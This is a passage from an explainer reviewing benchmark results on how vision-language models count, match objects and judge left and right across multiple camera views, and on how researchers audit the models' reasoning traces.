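| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 38.5 | 92.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.0 | 63.3 | 35.0 | 86.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0 | 70.7 | 34.0 | 85.3 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 52.3 | 28.5 | 73.0 | 47.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 43.3 | 18.5 | 75.0 | 55.3 |
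| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.0 | 57.3 | 14.5 | 80.7 | 50.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 54.0 | 26.7 | 4.5 | 64.7 | 50.0 |

These models do not include GPT-6 or the newest Claude models, which may well count better.

The answers to complete-overlap questions are evidently easier to guess, presumably because they are often small numbers, so poor matching doesn't account for the whole drop on complementary views. Suhas and colleagues also ran four models without any images, and Qwen3-VL-32B still got 37.5 percent right on complete overlap but only 7.0 percent on complementary views.

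A fairer comparison is how much the images raise the models' scores. Across the four models, they added 35 to 44 points on subset questions and 13 to 27 points on complementary questions. Complete-overlap questions are a poor benchmark here, because the images added about 15 points to LLaVA-OneVision-2's score both on those questions and on complementary ones. The difference between subset and complementary questions is still large enough to suggest that models have trouble when they have to match objects.

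### Which way the counts go wrong

To see how the four models arrived at their totals, Suhas and colleagues had them count the objects in each view separately. They then compared each model's total for both views with the larger of its two counts and with their sum. On complementary views, Qwen3-VL-32B's total equalled the larger count in 39.0 percent of cases and the sum in 18.0 percent. The figures were 51.0 and 11.0 percent for InternVL3.5-38B, 62.0 and 4.5 percent for LLaVA-OneVision-2, and 34.0 and 17.5 percent for Gemma-4-31B.

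In this test, models answer 4 more often than 7, so they seem to miss objects that appear in only one view more often than they count shared objects twice. This does not prove that they compute a maximum, because small counts can match a rule by chance and at least a third of each model's answers fit neither rule.

The complete-overlap questions give the best estimate of how often a model treats one place as two, because adding the two images' counts there means counting every object twice. The answers equalled that sum in 4.0 to 13.5 percent of cases. The instructions make this error less likely by stating that both images show the same scene and warning against counting anything twice. Without them, a model might make the error more often.

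Chen and Guo found the opposite tendency in TriViewBench, whose scenes are computer-generated arrangements of up to ten objects, seen from the front, the side and above. Models mostly undercounted when given a single view. With all three views, 36.8 percent of the answers were too high and 18.2 percent too low. Chen and Guo attribute the overcounting to models counting the same object once per view.

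Their explanation is plausible for some objects but not for whole scenes. A model that counted every object once in each of the three pictures would answer 15 for a scene of five objects, an error of 10. The average error was 0.90, and since about 45 percent of the answers were exactly right, the wrong ones were off by 1.6 on average. Most of these models must have recognised that the pictures showed one scene, then failed to match one or two objects.

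The two benchmarks differ in ways that could explain the different directions. In TriViewBench most objects appear in several views, so a model has many chances to count an object twice and few to miss it. Seeing an object from above also changes its appearance more than moving a few steps to the side does. In OneScene-Bench the two views come from nearby moments in one recording, which makes shared objects easier to recognise.

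### Adding more views

Each added view gives a model more evidence but also more matches to get right. Suhas and colleagues extended the complete-overlap questions from two views to as many as six, choosing the extra views so that all showed the same objects and the answer stayed the same. Accuracy rose at first for all four models they tested, but peaked before the sixth view for each.

*SSMNBench* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on people instead of objects and found that extra views can lower accuracy. The researchers gave models just enough views to count the people in a crowded scene, usually two, and then added unnecessary views. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 44.0 percent to 39.7 percent with one extra view and 34.7 percent with two, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Human accuracy fell only from 90.3 to 87.0 percent with two extra views. The effect varies by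 model. Qwen3-32B stayed between 41 and 43 percent throughout.

GPT-5.2 did use the views it needed, since its accuracy fell to 25.3 percent when Guo and colleagues removed one of them. They also read 660 wrong answers from three models across all their tasks. About two-thirds of the errors in combining views were failures to reconcile conflicting evidence. In the other third, the model relied on one view and ignored the rest. Ignoring a view in a counting question has the same effect as taking the larger count.

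Extra views clearly help in other tasks. In *MultiView-Bench*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2026) asked models where one object lies relative to another along three axes drawn into the scene. Going from one view to six raised the scores of all eight newer models they tested, by 25.5 points on average. In this task a single view often leaves the position ambiguous, so extra views add missing information, and the coloured axes are easy to recognise from any side. In the extended OneScene-Bench questions, by contrast, the first view already shows every object. Additional views can show an object more clearly but cannot add a new one, and with each view the model has another chance to match the wrong objects.

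### The test with edited images

Two views can differ without contradicting each other. View 1 does not show the bin, for example, because the bin is beside the camera and outside the picture. To test whether models understand this, Suhas and colleagues used an image generator to paste an object or a visual flaw into one view of each of 300 pairs. In half of the pairs, the edit is in a part of the scene that only that view covers, so the views are still consistent. In the other half, both views cover that part of the scene but only one shows the edit, so they contradict each other.

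In the example room, suppose someone pastes a stool into View 2 at the position (2, −3), close to the bin. It would lie at a bearing of about 63 degrees from the first camera, well outside the picture, so it should not appear in View 1. If the stool were at (2, 2) instead, its bearing would be about 18 degrees, between the chair and the lamp, where nothing blocks it. Its absence from View 1 would then be a contradiction. A model that only compares the two pictures can't tell these edits apart, because the stool is missing from View 1 in both cases. It also needs some idea of what the first camera covers.

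All twelve models scored between 47.0 and 55.7 percent. Random guessing on the 300 pairs would score between about 44 and 56 percent 95 percent of the time, so none of these results is clearly better than chance. LLaVA-OneVision-2 and Phi-4-multimodal answered "consistent" every time, which gives exactly 50 percent. LLaVA-OneVision-2 did the same when it received no images.

A model that always answers "consistent" makes the opposite error to treating one place as two, because it accepts any two pictures as views of one scene, even when they contradict each other. The prompt also favors this answer by introducing the images as "different views of a scene". A low score on complementary counting therefore shows that a model cannot identify which objects the views share, while a score of 50 percent on this test shows that it cannot tell which differences matter. Neither result shows that models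 generally take the views for two places. Both tests require the model to know where the views overlap.

The score alone does not identify the cause. A model that overlooks the pasted object will answer "consistent", while one that notices every edit and treats each as a contradiction will answer "inconsistent". Both will get half the questions right. Suhas and colleagues report that models responded similarly to the two kinds of edit.

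### Which object is nearer

The same models do far better on the last 300 questions in OneScene-Bench, which name three objects, A, B and C, and ask whether B is nearer to A or to C. GPT-5.5 got 92.7 percent right and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 89.7 percent. Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 64.7 percent. The exception, Kimi-VL, got 15.7 percent because it often answered "B", which was not an option.

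These questions require much less matching. The object names usually identify which object is meant, so a model does not have to pick out one chair among several. A rough estimate of the distances is often enough, and one view may provide it. In the example room, View 1 alone shows that the plant is nearer to the box (2 metres) than to the chair (about 3.2). Suhas and colleagues preferred questions where the second view adds something useful, but they did not exclude questions that one view could answer. Some answers can also be inferred from the names. Without any images, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 63.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The high scores are good evidence that models can compare distances between objects, but little evidence that they can match objects across views.

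### People, reworded questions and camera order

*Seeing from Another Perspective* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced All-Angles Bench, an older test of some of the same abilities. It has 2,132 questions about 90 real scenes, such as a basketball court or a kitchen, each filmed by at least three cameras. The six tasks are counting, identifying attributes, judging relative distance, judging relative direction, tracking how something moves or changes between views, and working out how the cameras are arranged. Each question has three options, so guessing gets about 33 percent right.

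Many of the counting questions ask how many people are in the scene. Models usually succeeded when one camera captured everybody and often failed when the people were spread over several views. GPT-4o sometimes gave the largest number of people in any one view, the same shortcut that leads to 4 in the example room. On the full set of counting questions, GPT-4o got 43.0 percent right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.4 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 64.9 percent. Humans got 86.3 percent right on a smaller sample.

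Yeh and colleagues also wrote a second version of most questions outside the counting task, either rewording the question or swapping the views. One question might ask the model to find the man in the yellow hoodie from View 1 in View 2, and the second version would ask it to find the man from View 2 in View 1. A model that has matched the man across the two views should get both right. On relative direction, all six models in this comparison got one version right and the other wrong in more than 40 percent of pairs. On relative distance, the figure was about 40 percent for five of the models and about 70 percent for GPT-4o.

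These figures are close to what guessing would produce. A model that picks among three options at random has about a 44 percent chance (2 × 1/3 × 2/3) of getting exactly one of its two answers right. If the two answers are independent, this chance can't exceed 50 percent, whatever the model's accuracy, so GPT-4o's 70 percent needs another explanation. The model may have kept choosing the same answer after a change that made a different answer correct.

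Swapping two images can change many of a model's individual answers without changing its overall accuracy, as long as about as many answers become right as become wrong. When Suhas and colleagues swapped the two images for four models on five tasks in OneScene-Bench, accuracy changed by four points or less in 18 of the 20 cases. Many individual answers may still have changed, which only a comparison of paired answers, like the one by Yeh and colleagues, can reveal.

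The gap between people and models was widest when they had to order the cameras around the scene. People got 88.9 percent right, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each got 38.9 percent, and GPT-4o got 16.7 percent. These percentages fit a sample of just 18 questions, so the comparison is small. But on the full set of camera questions, the best of the 27 models reached only 43.8 percent, and many scored below chance.

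To see where the models went wrong, Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash place objects and cameras on a 10 × 10 grid. Both models were moderately good at laying out a scene from one view but poor at aligning two views. With the cameras misplaced, they also got the direction wrong when following a person's movement from one view to the other.

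## Confusing left and right after a turn

A model can match the box and the chair correctly across the two views and still get their sides wrong. The chair is to the right of the box in View 1 and to the left of it in View 2. Both statements are true because "right" means the camera's right, which is east in View 1 and south in View 2. If a model copies "the chair is to the right of the box" from its description of View 1 into its reasoning about View 2, the statement is no longer true.

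The offset formula shows when a left-right relation can safely be copied from one view to another. The arrow from the box to the chair is (3, 3), which points north-east. Its dot product with the right vector r is +3 in View 1, where r = (1, 0), and −3 in View 2, where r = (0, −1). The product is positive for the half of all camera directions that run from south-west through north to north-east. So the copied relation stays true if a north-facing camera turns up to 45 degrees to the right, and becomes false if it turns further.

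### The turning rule

When a camera or a person turns on the spot, every bearing changes by the same amount:

new bearing = old bearing − angle turned to the right

A left turn counts as a negative angle. If the result falls outside the range from −180 to 180 degrees, adding or subtracting 360 brings it back.

From View 2, the bin is at +29.7 degrees. After a 90-degree right turn, it is at 29.7 − 90 = −60.3 degrees, so it is ahead and to the left. Dot products give the same angle. The camera is still at (−5, 0) but now faces south, so f = (0, −1) and r = (−1, 0). The arrow from the camera to the bin is (7, −4), so the depth is 4, the offset is −7, and the angle is arctan(−7/4) ≈ −60.3 degrees.

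A model might instead write this (the trace is invented):

> In View 2 the bin is on my right. I turn 90 degrees to the right, towards the side where the bin is. The bin is still on my right.

The turn goes towards the bin but overshoots it by 60 degrees. The same reasoning would give the correct answer for any right turn of less than about 30 degrees.

Another unreliable shortcut is to swap left and right after every turn. This works for the bin but not for the chair, whose direction changes from −26.6 to −116.6 degrees, so it stays on the left, now slightly behind the camera. A half turn swaps the side of every object, but a quarter turn does so for only half of the possible directions.

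The rule accounts for the camera's rotation but not its change in position. Between View 1 and View 2, the camera turned 90 degrees to the right, which alone would shift the chair's bearing from +8.1 to −81.9 degrees. The chair's actual bearing in View 2 is −26.6 degrees. The 55-degree difference comes from the camera's move to the west side of the room, so a model also needs the positions of the camera and the chair.

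### Another person's left

Suppose someone sits on the chair at (1, 3) and faces south, towards the camera of View 1. Their right hand points west, so the box is on their right and the lamp on their left, the opposite of what View 1 shows. If they face west instead, their left hand points south. Everything else in the room is south of the chair, so the box (at −45 degrees) and the lamp (at about −108 degrees) are both on their left.

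| Person on the chair | Object | Correct side | Copied from View 1 | Swapped from View 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing south | Lamp | left | right | left |
| Facing south | Box | right | left | right |
| Facing west | Lamp | left | right | left |
| Facing west | Box | left | left | right |

Questions about a person who faces the camera cannot show whether a model worked out that person's point of view or just swapped left and right, but a question with a quarter turn can show this if it covers more than one object.

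### Four possible causes

A wrong "left" has several possible causes, and the answer alone rarely identifies the one at work.

- The model reads the direction off the picture. It reports the side of the image on which the object appears, whatever viewpoint the question specifies. Such a model gives the same answer when someone changes only the viewpoint in the question.
- The model anchors on the last image. Asked about View 1, it answers as if from View 2 because View 2 came last, and says that the chair is to the left of the box. Showing the images in the other order would change its answer.
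- The model misjudges how the camera turned, as in the invented trace where View 2 faces south. It does badly when asked about the turn itself, and its answer improves when the question states the correct turn.
- The model slips when it converts between egocentric and allocentric directions. It may know that the camera faces east and then write that south is on the camera's left. This error remains when the question supplies the layout and the turn.

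MMSI-Bench's category of situation-transformation errors covers the last of these and part of the first.

### Reading directions off the picture

*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models on 2,739 questions that build up to perspective-taking, which is working out how a scene looks from somewhere else. In the easier questions, a model has to recognise an object from a new side, say which of two objects is on the left in a single image, or say which way one object moved or turned. The hardest questions are about a table with several objects, seen from a new side. People got 91.2 percent right overall, and GPT-5, the best model, got 78.5 percent.

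One of the tests shows a person's face before and after a turn and asks which way the person turned, either as the viewer sees it or from the person's own perspective. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 97 percent of the viewer questions correctly, but only about 17 percent of the questions about the person's perspective. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model was not guessing on the second kind but mostly giving the viewer's answer to both. GPT-5 scored about the same on both kinds, with 81 and 78 percent.

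This test is less useful for comparing models with people. People scored about 80 percent on the person's own perspective but only about 62 percent on the viewer's, so they seem to have leaned the other way, toward the person's perspective, or found the wording unclear.

*LeRF* (2026) gives examples of the same error in ordinary scenes. When asked where a person in red shorts was from the viewpoint of someone wearing red gloves, three models answered "left", which was the person's position from the camera's viewpoint. The correct answer was "right". In another picture, the models counted one person on a cat's right when there were two. The paper uses these examples to show the advantages of a new method, so they don't indicate how common the error is, but failure to recognise the people or the cat does not explain the mistakes.

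The image did not help Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, answer questions that required another viewpoint. According to *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026), removing the image lowered the model's accuracy by 14.8 percent on questions from the camera's viewpoint but raised it by 1.1 percent on questions from other viewpoints.

Left and right in the picture can mislead even when the question is about the camera's own viewpoint. Suppose a clock hangs in the example room at (3, 5). From the camera of View 1, its offset is 3 metres and its depth is 9 metres, so its bearing is about 18 degrees, while the lamp's is about 27 degrees. The clock is a metre further to the camera's right than the lamp, but it appears to the left of the lamp in the picture because it is further away and so looks closer to the centre.

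*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind. Its 3,862 questions about 182 scanned indoor scenes ask where things are, or where they would be if somebody moved an object or rotated the whole room. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest of the 21 models, at 58.0 percent, compared with 87.2 percent for people and about 26 percent for guessing. One published question asked for the direction from one object to another on the floor, relative to the first camera. Some answers relied on left and right in the picture, and others used the last image instead of the first.

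That case is the clearest evidence of anchoring on the last image, but it is only one case, and Li and colleagues do not say how often this happens. Their scores better measure how hard it is to take another viewpoint. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 39.3 percent of direction questions correctly from a camera's viewpoint and 16.2 percent from an object's. It scored 6.0 percent, far below chance, on the simplest object questions, which require imagining being one object and facing a second, then saying where a third is.

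A score that low suggests a consistent mistake. The four options in these questions are 90 degrees apart, so if a model uses a viewpoint that is off by a quarter or half turn, its wrong answer will be one of the options. The larger Qwen3.7-Plus had a much smaller gap, scoring 53.9 percent from a camera's viewpoint and 48.3 percent from an object's.

### Misjudging the turn

SpinBench also tests whether models can perceive a turn. It shows one object before and after it rotates on the spot and asks whether the rotation was clockwise. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.02 for cars and 0.06 for household objects, GPT-5 scored 0.50 and 0.12, and people scored 1.00 and 0.93. An object spinning in front of a still camera looks much the same as a still object with a camera circling it in the opposite direction, so a model that fails this test probably has trouble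 judging camera movement too, although in the room the background would give it more cues.

*m2sv* (short for map-to-street-view; Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) gives a model a map of a road junction, with north at the top, and a street-level photograph taken from the middle of that junction. Labelled arrows on the map show two to seven possible directions, and the model has to say which one the camera faced. Since the location is known, the model only has to work out how far the camera's view is turned from north.

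The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, got 65.2 percent right. GPT-5 got 57.2 percent, and guessing would give about 31 percent. Eight people averaged 72.0 percent on a sample of 200 questions, and one of the dataset's authors got 95 percent. Most of the gap between the average person and Gemini came from the questions that took people longest, where people got 63 percent right and Gemini 50 percent. On the third that people answered fastest, people scored 83 percent and Gemini 82 percent.

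Three-way junctions with nearly evenly spaced roads were especially hard for the models. Gemini 3 Pro got 59 percent of these right, compared with 73 percent at junctions where a side road meets a fairly straight main road. People took about 15 seconds on both kinds. When the roads are evenly spaced, the layout looks similar in every direction, so a model has to check which buildings are on the left and which are on the right.

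Left and right are easy to confuse on a map because someone who looks south has east on their left, although east is on the right of the map. In one case that Shin and colleagues present, the correct road curved left in both the photograph and the map, but the model wrote that it curved right and rejected it. In another, the model placed a commercial building on the left and a house on the right, as in the photograph, but then said this was the opposite of the photograph. Both would count as choosing the wrong direction, although the first is a conversion error and in the second the model converted correctly and then contradicted itself.

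People can also make systematic errors here. One person answered only 22 percent of the questions correctly, with a typical error of 150 degrees, because they had mistaken the labelled marker for the camera's position and so read almost every direction backwards. The cause could be identified from the size of the error but not from the score, and the same check would work for models.

*REMAP* combines a map with several views instead of one. Models have to find a target location in a simulated triangular room by aligning the map with views from inside it. The best of the 17 models tested did better than guessing but scored well below the human average. They were consistently weak with representations based on the triangle's sides, even when these gave very distinctive clues. This suggests that the models did not make full use of geometry from which they could have worked out their orientation.

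Intermediate views help models keep track of a turn. SpaceCast-Bench questions usually link two distant views with intermediate ones. When Li and colleagues removed the intermediate views, average accuracy on compass directions fell from 39.9 to 34.6 percent. Accuracy from a camera's or an object's viewpoint fell by less than 2 points.

### Converting between viewpoints

Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues try to separate a model's ability to see how objects are arranged from its ability to work out how they would look from another viewpoint. One group of their questions states how two objects are arranged from the front, for example that a tin is closer than a box, and asks what somebody would see from the back or from one side. The model does not need the picture to answer these. A second group asks the same thing without stating the arrangement, and a third asks the model to pick the image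 taken from a given side.

For a view from the back, the model only has to swap left and right, or near and far, but for a view from the side, it has to turn distance into left or right. In the example room, the chair is 3 metres further away than the box in View 1, and 3 metres further left than the box in View 2, which is seen from the left. The scores below again run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect.

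| Question | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right in a single image | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| From the back, arrangement stated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| From the back, picture only | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| From the side, arrangement stated | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| From the side, picture only | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Choose the image taken from a given side | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

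When the question gave the arrangement in words, with no picture, all three models answered every half-turn question correctly, but none came close to people on the quarter turn. Errors in reading a picture therefore cannot explain the gap. GPT-5 lost a further 0.15 when it had to get the arrangement from a picture, so it had some trouble with both reading the picture and working out the turn. Four of the smallest models got less than 10 percent of even the half-turn questions right, which means they almost always repeated the arrangement as seen from the front.

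A small experiment in *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (2026) also suggests that the difficulty lies in converting between allocentric and egocentric maps. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 41.4 percent on a subset of MindCube when given an allocentric map of the scene, and 52.2 percent when also given an egocentric map. A model that converted easily between the two would have gained little from the second map.

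For stronger and newer models, working out the scene's layout may be the bigger problem. When Li and colleagues added the scene's 3D data to the question as text, proprietary models gained 30.7 points on average and general-purpose open models gained 10.9, while models trained specially for spatial tasks lost 3.3. With coordinates, a model can calculate the answer in much the same way as with the dot products, whereas the SpinBench questions give it only words such as "closer". The gains also cover questions about distance and hidden objects, so the 30.7 points don't measure left-right errors alone.

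In MultiView-Bench, Zhang, Sui and colleagues looked for the step at which models go wrong. Coloured rods mark the axes in the benchmark's images, and the answer gives a direction (positive, negative or level) along each axis. They divided the task into four steps: identifying the objects, describing their positions in the picture, working out which way each axis points, and translating the positions into 3D. Models usually managed the first two steps and failed at the third.

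The researchers drew this conclusion from reading the models' answers, and they do not report how many failed at each step. A second experiment supports it. They replaced the slanted views with flat ones from the front, side and top, where each visible axis runs straight across or straight up. The average score rose from 47.1 to 77.5 percent for eight newer models and from 18.6 to 37.0 percent for seven older ones. Flat views make the axes easier to read, but they also make the objects' positions easier to compare.

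### Knowing another viewpoint but not using it

A model may be able to work out what someone else sees and still answer from its own viewpoint. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) tested nine recent models on the director task from psychology, in which a director asks a participant for a block. One of the blocks that fit the request is visible to the participant but hidden from the director, so the sensible choice is a block that the director can see.

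The models were right 71.3 percent of the time when asked directly which blocks the director could see. They were right only 12.0 percent of the time when just asked to carry out the request, and in 77.8 percent of cases they moved the hidden block. Seven of the nine models failed all 12 of these trials, Claude Opus 4.7 failed 11, and Gemini 3 Pro passed all 12.

When the models first had to state what the director could see, their score on the request rose to 59.3 percent. GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10 correct out of 12, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0 to 12, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. The task tests visibility rather than left and right, but it suggests that some models may make errors such as those in *LeRF* because the question doesn't prompt them to use another viewpoint, even though they can. They may then give directions as they appear in the picture.

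### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. On the main MultiView-Bench task, where guessing gives 3.7 percent, GPT-4o scored 2.0 percent, GPT-5 49.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, 63.3 percent. Zhang, Sui and colleagues also rotated the axes in the flat views away from their usual directions:

| Rotation of the axes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
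|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 19.7 | 63.7 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| 45° | 19.0 | 48.7 | 60.7 | 75.7 |
| 90° | 2.7 | 51.0 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| 135° | 3.3 | 40.0 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| 180° | 0.7 | 58.7 | 83.7 | 82.3 |

GPT-4o's scores are consistent with ignoring the rods and using the textbook directions instead. That method still gives many correct answers after a 45-degree rotation but hardly any after a half turn. The two newest models in the table do about as well after a half turn as with no rotation, so they must be using the rods.

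The newest models recover at 90 and 180 degrees but still lose between 8 and 24 points at 45 and 135 degrees. This pattern would make sense if they swap and reverse labels instead of rotating anything. People show a different pattern. *4MT-VLM* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shepard and Metzler, which found that the time people need to match two objects grows steadily with the angle between them. But slanted axes also make positions harder to read off, and the models' lower scores at 45 and 135 degrees may simply reflect that.

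Rotating a whole room also no longer seems to be a special problem for the best models. In SpaceCast-Bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 67.1 percent on questions about unrotated scenes and 69.4 percent on questions about the same kind of scene after an imagined rotation of 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 39.9 and 22.8 percent. The two sets contain different types of question, so the small rise for Gemini means little. Li and colleagues also show a case in which models swapped left and right instead of rotating the layout, the same shortcut that fails for the chair after a quarter turn.

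The gap remains widest when a question combines a turn with positions. On MMSI-Bench, GPT-6 improved far more on questions about camera motion than on questions about where an object lies relative to a camera. On ReMindView-Bench, the test set built by Xue and colleagues, models also do worse when a question changes the perspective. The published scores for SpinBench and m2sv include no models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it is unclear how GPT-6 or the newest Claude models would do on a quarter turn described in words, or on a junction with three evenly spaced roads.

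## How a wrong reasoning trace can still read as coherent

The invented trace in which View 2 faces south describes both pictures correctly but gets the direction from the box to the bin wrong. A reader has to know something about the room itself to find the mistake.

### Checking a trace claim by claim

Researchers who audit a trace split it into claims that are each true or false, compare every claim with what they know about the scene, and score the final answer separately. With the floor plan as the reference, the audit of the bin trace comes out like this:

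| Claim in the trace | Floor plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| View 1 faces north | The camera faces north | True |
| The chair is to the right of the box in View 1 | Offsets +1 and −2 | True |
| The chair is to the left of the box in View 2 | Offsets −3 and 0 | True |
| View 2 faces south | The camera faces east | False |
| The bin is to the right of the box in View 2 | Offsets +4 and 0 | True |
| Someone who faces south has west on the right | True in any room | True |
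| The bin is west of the box | 4 metres east and 4 metres south | False |

Five of the seven claims are true, including all three about where objects appear in a picture. The mistake about View 2 concerns how the pictures fit together, and it leads to the wrong conclusion. A wrong trace can read well in large part because most readers check what is easy to check against the pictures, and here the pictures confirm every claim about where an object appears.

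The share of true claims is a crude measure. If the model added ten more correct remarks about the pictures, the share would rise from 71 to 88 percent, but the answer would still be wrong. The measure also doesn't count omissions, such as the plant that View 2 should show if it faced south.

The result also depends on what the trace is checked against. With coordinates, a checker can test any claim about positions and directions. A human-written solution covers only one line of reasoning, so someone has to judge whether a different one is also valid. A list of the objects and relations in one image isn't enough to determine where a second camera was.

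### Right and wrong traces, right and wrong answers

Since the trace and the answer get separate scores, there are four possible combinations. These invented examples all answer the question of where the bin lies from the box:

| Trace | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The chair and the box show that View 2 faces east. The bin is further away than the box and to its right, so it is south-east. |
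| Right | Wrong | The same reasoning, after which the model picks the option "north-east". |
| Wrong | Right | View 2 faces south. The bin is further away than the box, so it is further south. It is also to the right, which is east. The bin is south-east. |
| Wrong | Wrong | View 2 faces south. The bin is to the right of the box, which is west. The bin is west. |

The wrong trace with the right answer contains two mistakes that cancel out. The camera faces east, not south, and someone facing south would have east on their left. Multiple-choice scoring gives this trace full credit.

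Yang and colleagues estimated how often this happens on MMSI-Bench, their set of hand-written questions, by having a model compare reasoning traces with the human solutions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 30.7 percent of the questions correctly but reasoned correctly on only 21.5 percent. If correct reasoning always led to the right answer, about three in ten of its right answers came with flawed reasoning. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.5, which answered about 40 percent correctly and reasoned correctly on 37.5 percent. GPT-4o had almost no gap, with about 30 percent for answers and 29.9 percent for reasoning.

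The figure for GPT-4o looks too good. It implies that the model reasoned badly on about 70 percent of the questions and almost never chose the right option on those, although random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Convincing wrong options could explain part of this. But the judging model was also given the correct answer, and it may have accepted flawed traces that reached it. If so, the real gap between answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy is wider than the figure suggests.

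### ReMindView-Bench and its phase scores

Xue and colleagues built ReMindView-Bench to find the phase of a reasoning trace in which the geometry goes wrong. It has over 50,000 multiple-choice questions set in 100 kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. A program generated the rooms, so the researchers know the exact position of every object and camera. This lets them calculate the right answer to each question and check any spatial relation that a model writes down.

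The image sets come in two kinds. In the object-centred sets, cameras placed around an object show it from different sides. In the view-centred sets, the camera stays in one place and rotates in 90-degree steps, so the images have no objects in common. Because a model can't work out these rotations by matching objects, the prompt includes them.

People answered 81.5 percent of a 660-question sample correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models, got 43.2 percent on the same sample and 43.1 percent on the full set, where guessing gives about 31 percent. GPT-4o got 38.6 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 37.5 percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

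In Xue and colleagues' results, all 15 models scored higher on "cross-frame" questions, which require several images, than on questions that one image can answer. This was true in both kinds of image set. In the object-centred sets, for example, GPT-4o got 41.8 percent of the cross-frame questions right and 32.3 percent of the others. Xue and colleagues write, however, that every model did worse on the cross-frame questions.

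Part of the reason is that guessing gets 32.2 percent of the cross-frame questions right in those sets, compared with 25.8 percent of the others. Once chance is subtracted, the models show no consistent pattern. GPT-4o was further above chance on the cross-frame questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the others. Only people did clearly worse on the cross-frame questions, scoring 76.3 percent compared with 89.6 percent on the others.

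The models' traces are better evidence that they have trouble combining views. The models wrote each trace in four numbered phases: description, alignment, inference and answer. Three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received each trace and the true spatial relations, then calculated the percentage of correct relations in each of the first three phases. Their instructions were to ignore the final answer and how well the text read. The table shows the average scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

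| Model | Final answer | Description | Alignment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Right | 73.2 | 43.8 | 32.6 |
| 3B | Wrong | 68.7 | 31.4 | 18.5 |
| 7B | Right | 76.1 | 58.2 | 36.3 |
| 7B | Wrong | 72.5 | 43.6 | 21.9 |
| 32B | Right | 81.9 | 63.5 | 38.8 |
| 32B | Wrong | 76.8 | 44.2 | 24.6 |

The descriptions are nearly as good in traces with wrong answers as in traces with right ones. For the 32B model, the difference is 5 points in the description phase, 19 in alignment and 14 in inference. Checking only the opening of a trace against the images would tell a reader very little about whether to believe the answer.

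Even when the 32B model answered correctly, more than 60 percent of the relations in its inference phase were false. A false relation may not matter to the question, and a model can also pick the right answer by chance when there are only two to four options.

Xue and colleagues conclude that the models perceive single views well but fail to keep the geometry consistent across views. The scores support this general conclusion, but they do not show that inference is a weakness separate from alignment, because a model that reasoned perfectly from a bad alignment would also score lower on inference. In the bin trace, one mistake about the camera produces a false conclusion two steps later, and an audit counts both as errors.

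The scores may also be too high. In the view-centred sets, the prompt gives the turns and tells the model to repeat them in the alignment phase, so a model can get that phase right by copying. Xue and colleagues do not report those sets separately. The judges also had to skip any object they could not match to the list of visible objects, so inventing an object did not lower a model's score.

### Whether the answer fits the reasoning

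In the self-consistency test by Xue and colleagues, a model checks its answer against its own trace and can reply only "consistent" or "inconsistent". The test uses no coordinates, so a trace can pass even if it is wrong about the whole room.

Right answers passed the self-consistency check more often than wrong ones at every model size. Xue and colleagues conclude from this that self-consistency is a robust indicator of sound reasoning, and that errors often arise from internal contradictions. But wrong answers also passed more often as model size increased, from 32.5 percent for the 3B model to 54.2 percent for the 32B model. The largest model therefore judged more than half of its wrong answers to be consistent with their reasoning.

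For a reader, what matters is how likely an answer is to be right once it has passed. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of right answers that pass and w the share of wrong answers that pass. Then:

chance that a passing answer is right = a × c / (a × c + (1 − a) × w)

For the 32B model, this is 0.375 × 0.836 / (0.375 × 0.836 + 0.625 × 0.542), or about 48 percent. The last column below gives the result for all three models, assuming the pass rates hold for the whole benchmark.

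| Model | Accuracy | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Chance that a passing answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 32.2 | 64.8 | 32.5 | 49 |
| 7B | 34.2 | 74.1 | 41.7 | 48 |
| 32B | 37.5 | 83.6 | 54.2 | 48 |

The largest model (32B) is more accurate than the smallest (3B), but its answers that pass the test are no more likely to be right than the smallest model's. Passing multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.0 for the 3B model and by only 1.5 for the 32B model. Failing is still a useful warning, since only about 18 percent of the 32B model's failing answers would be right.

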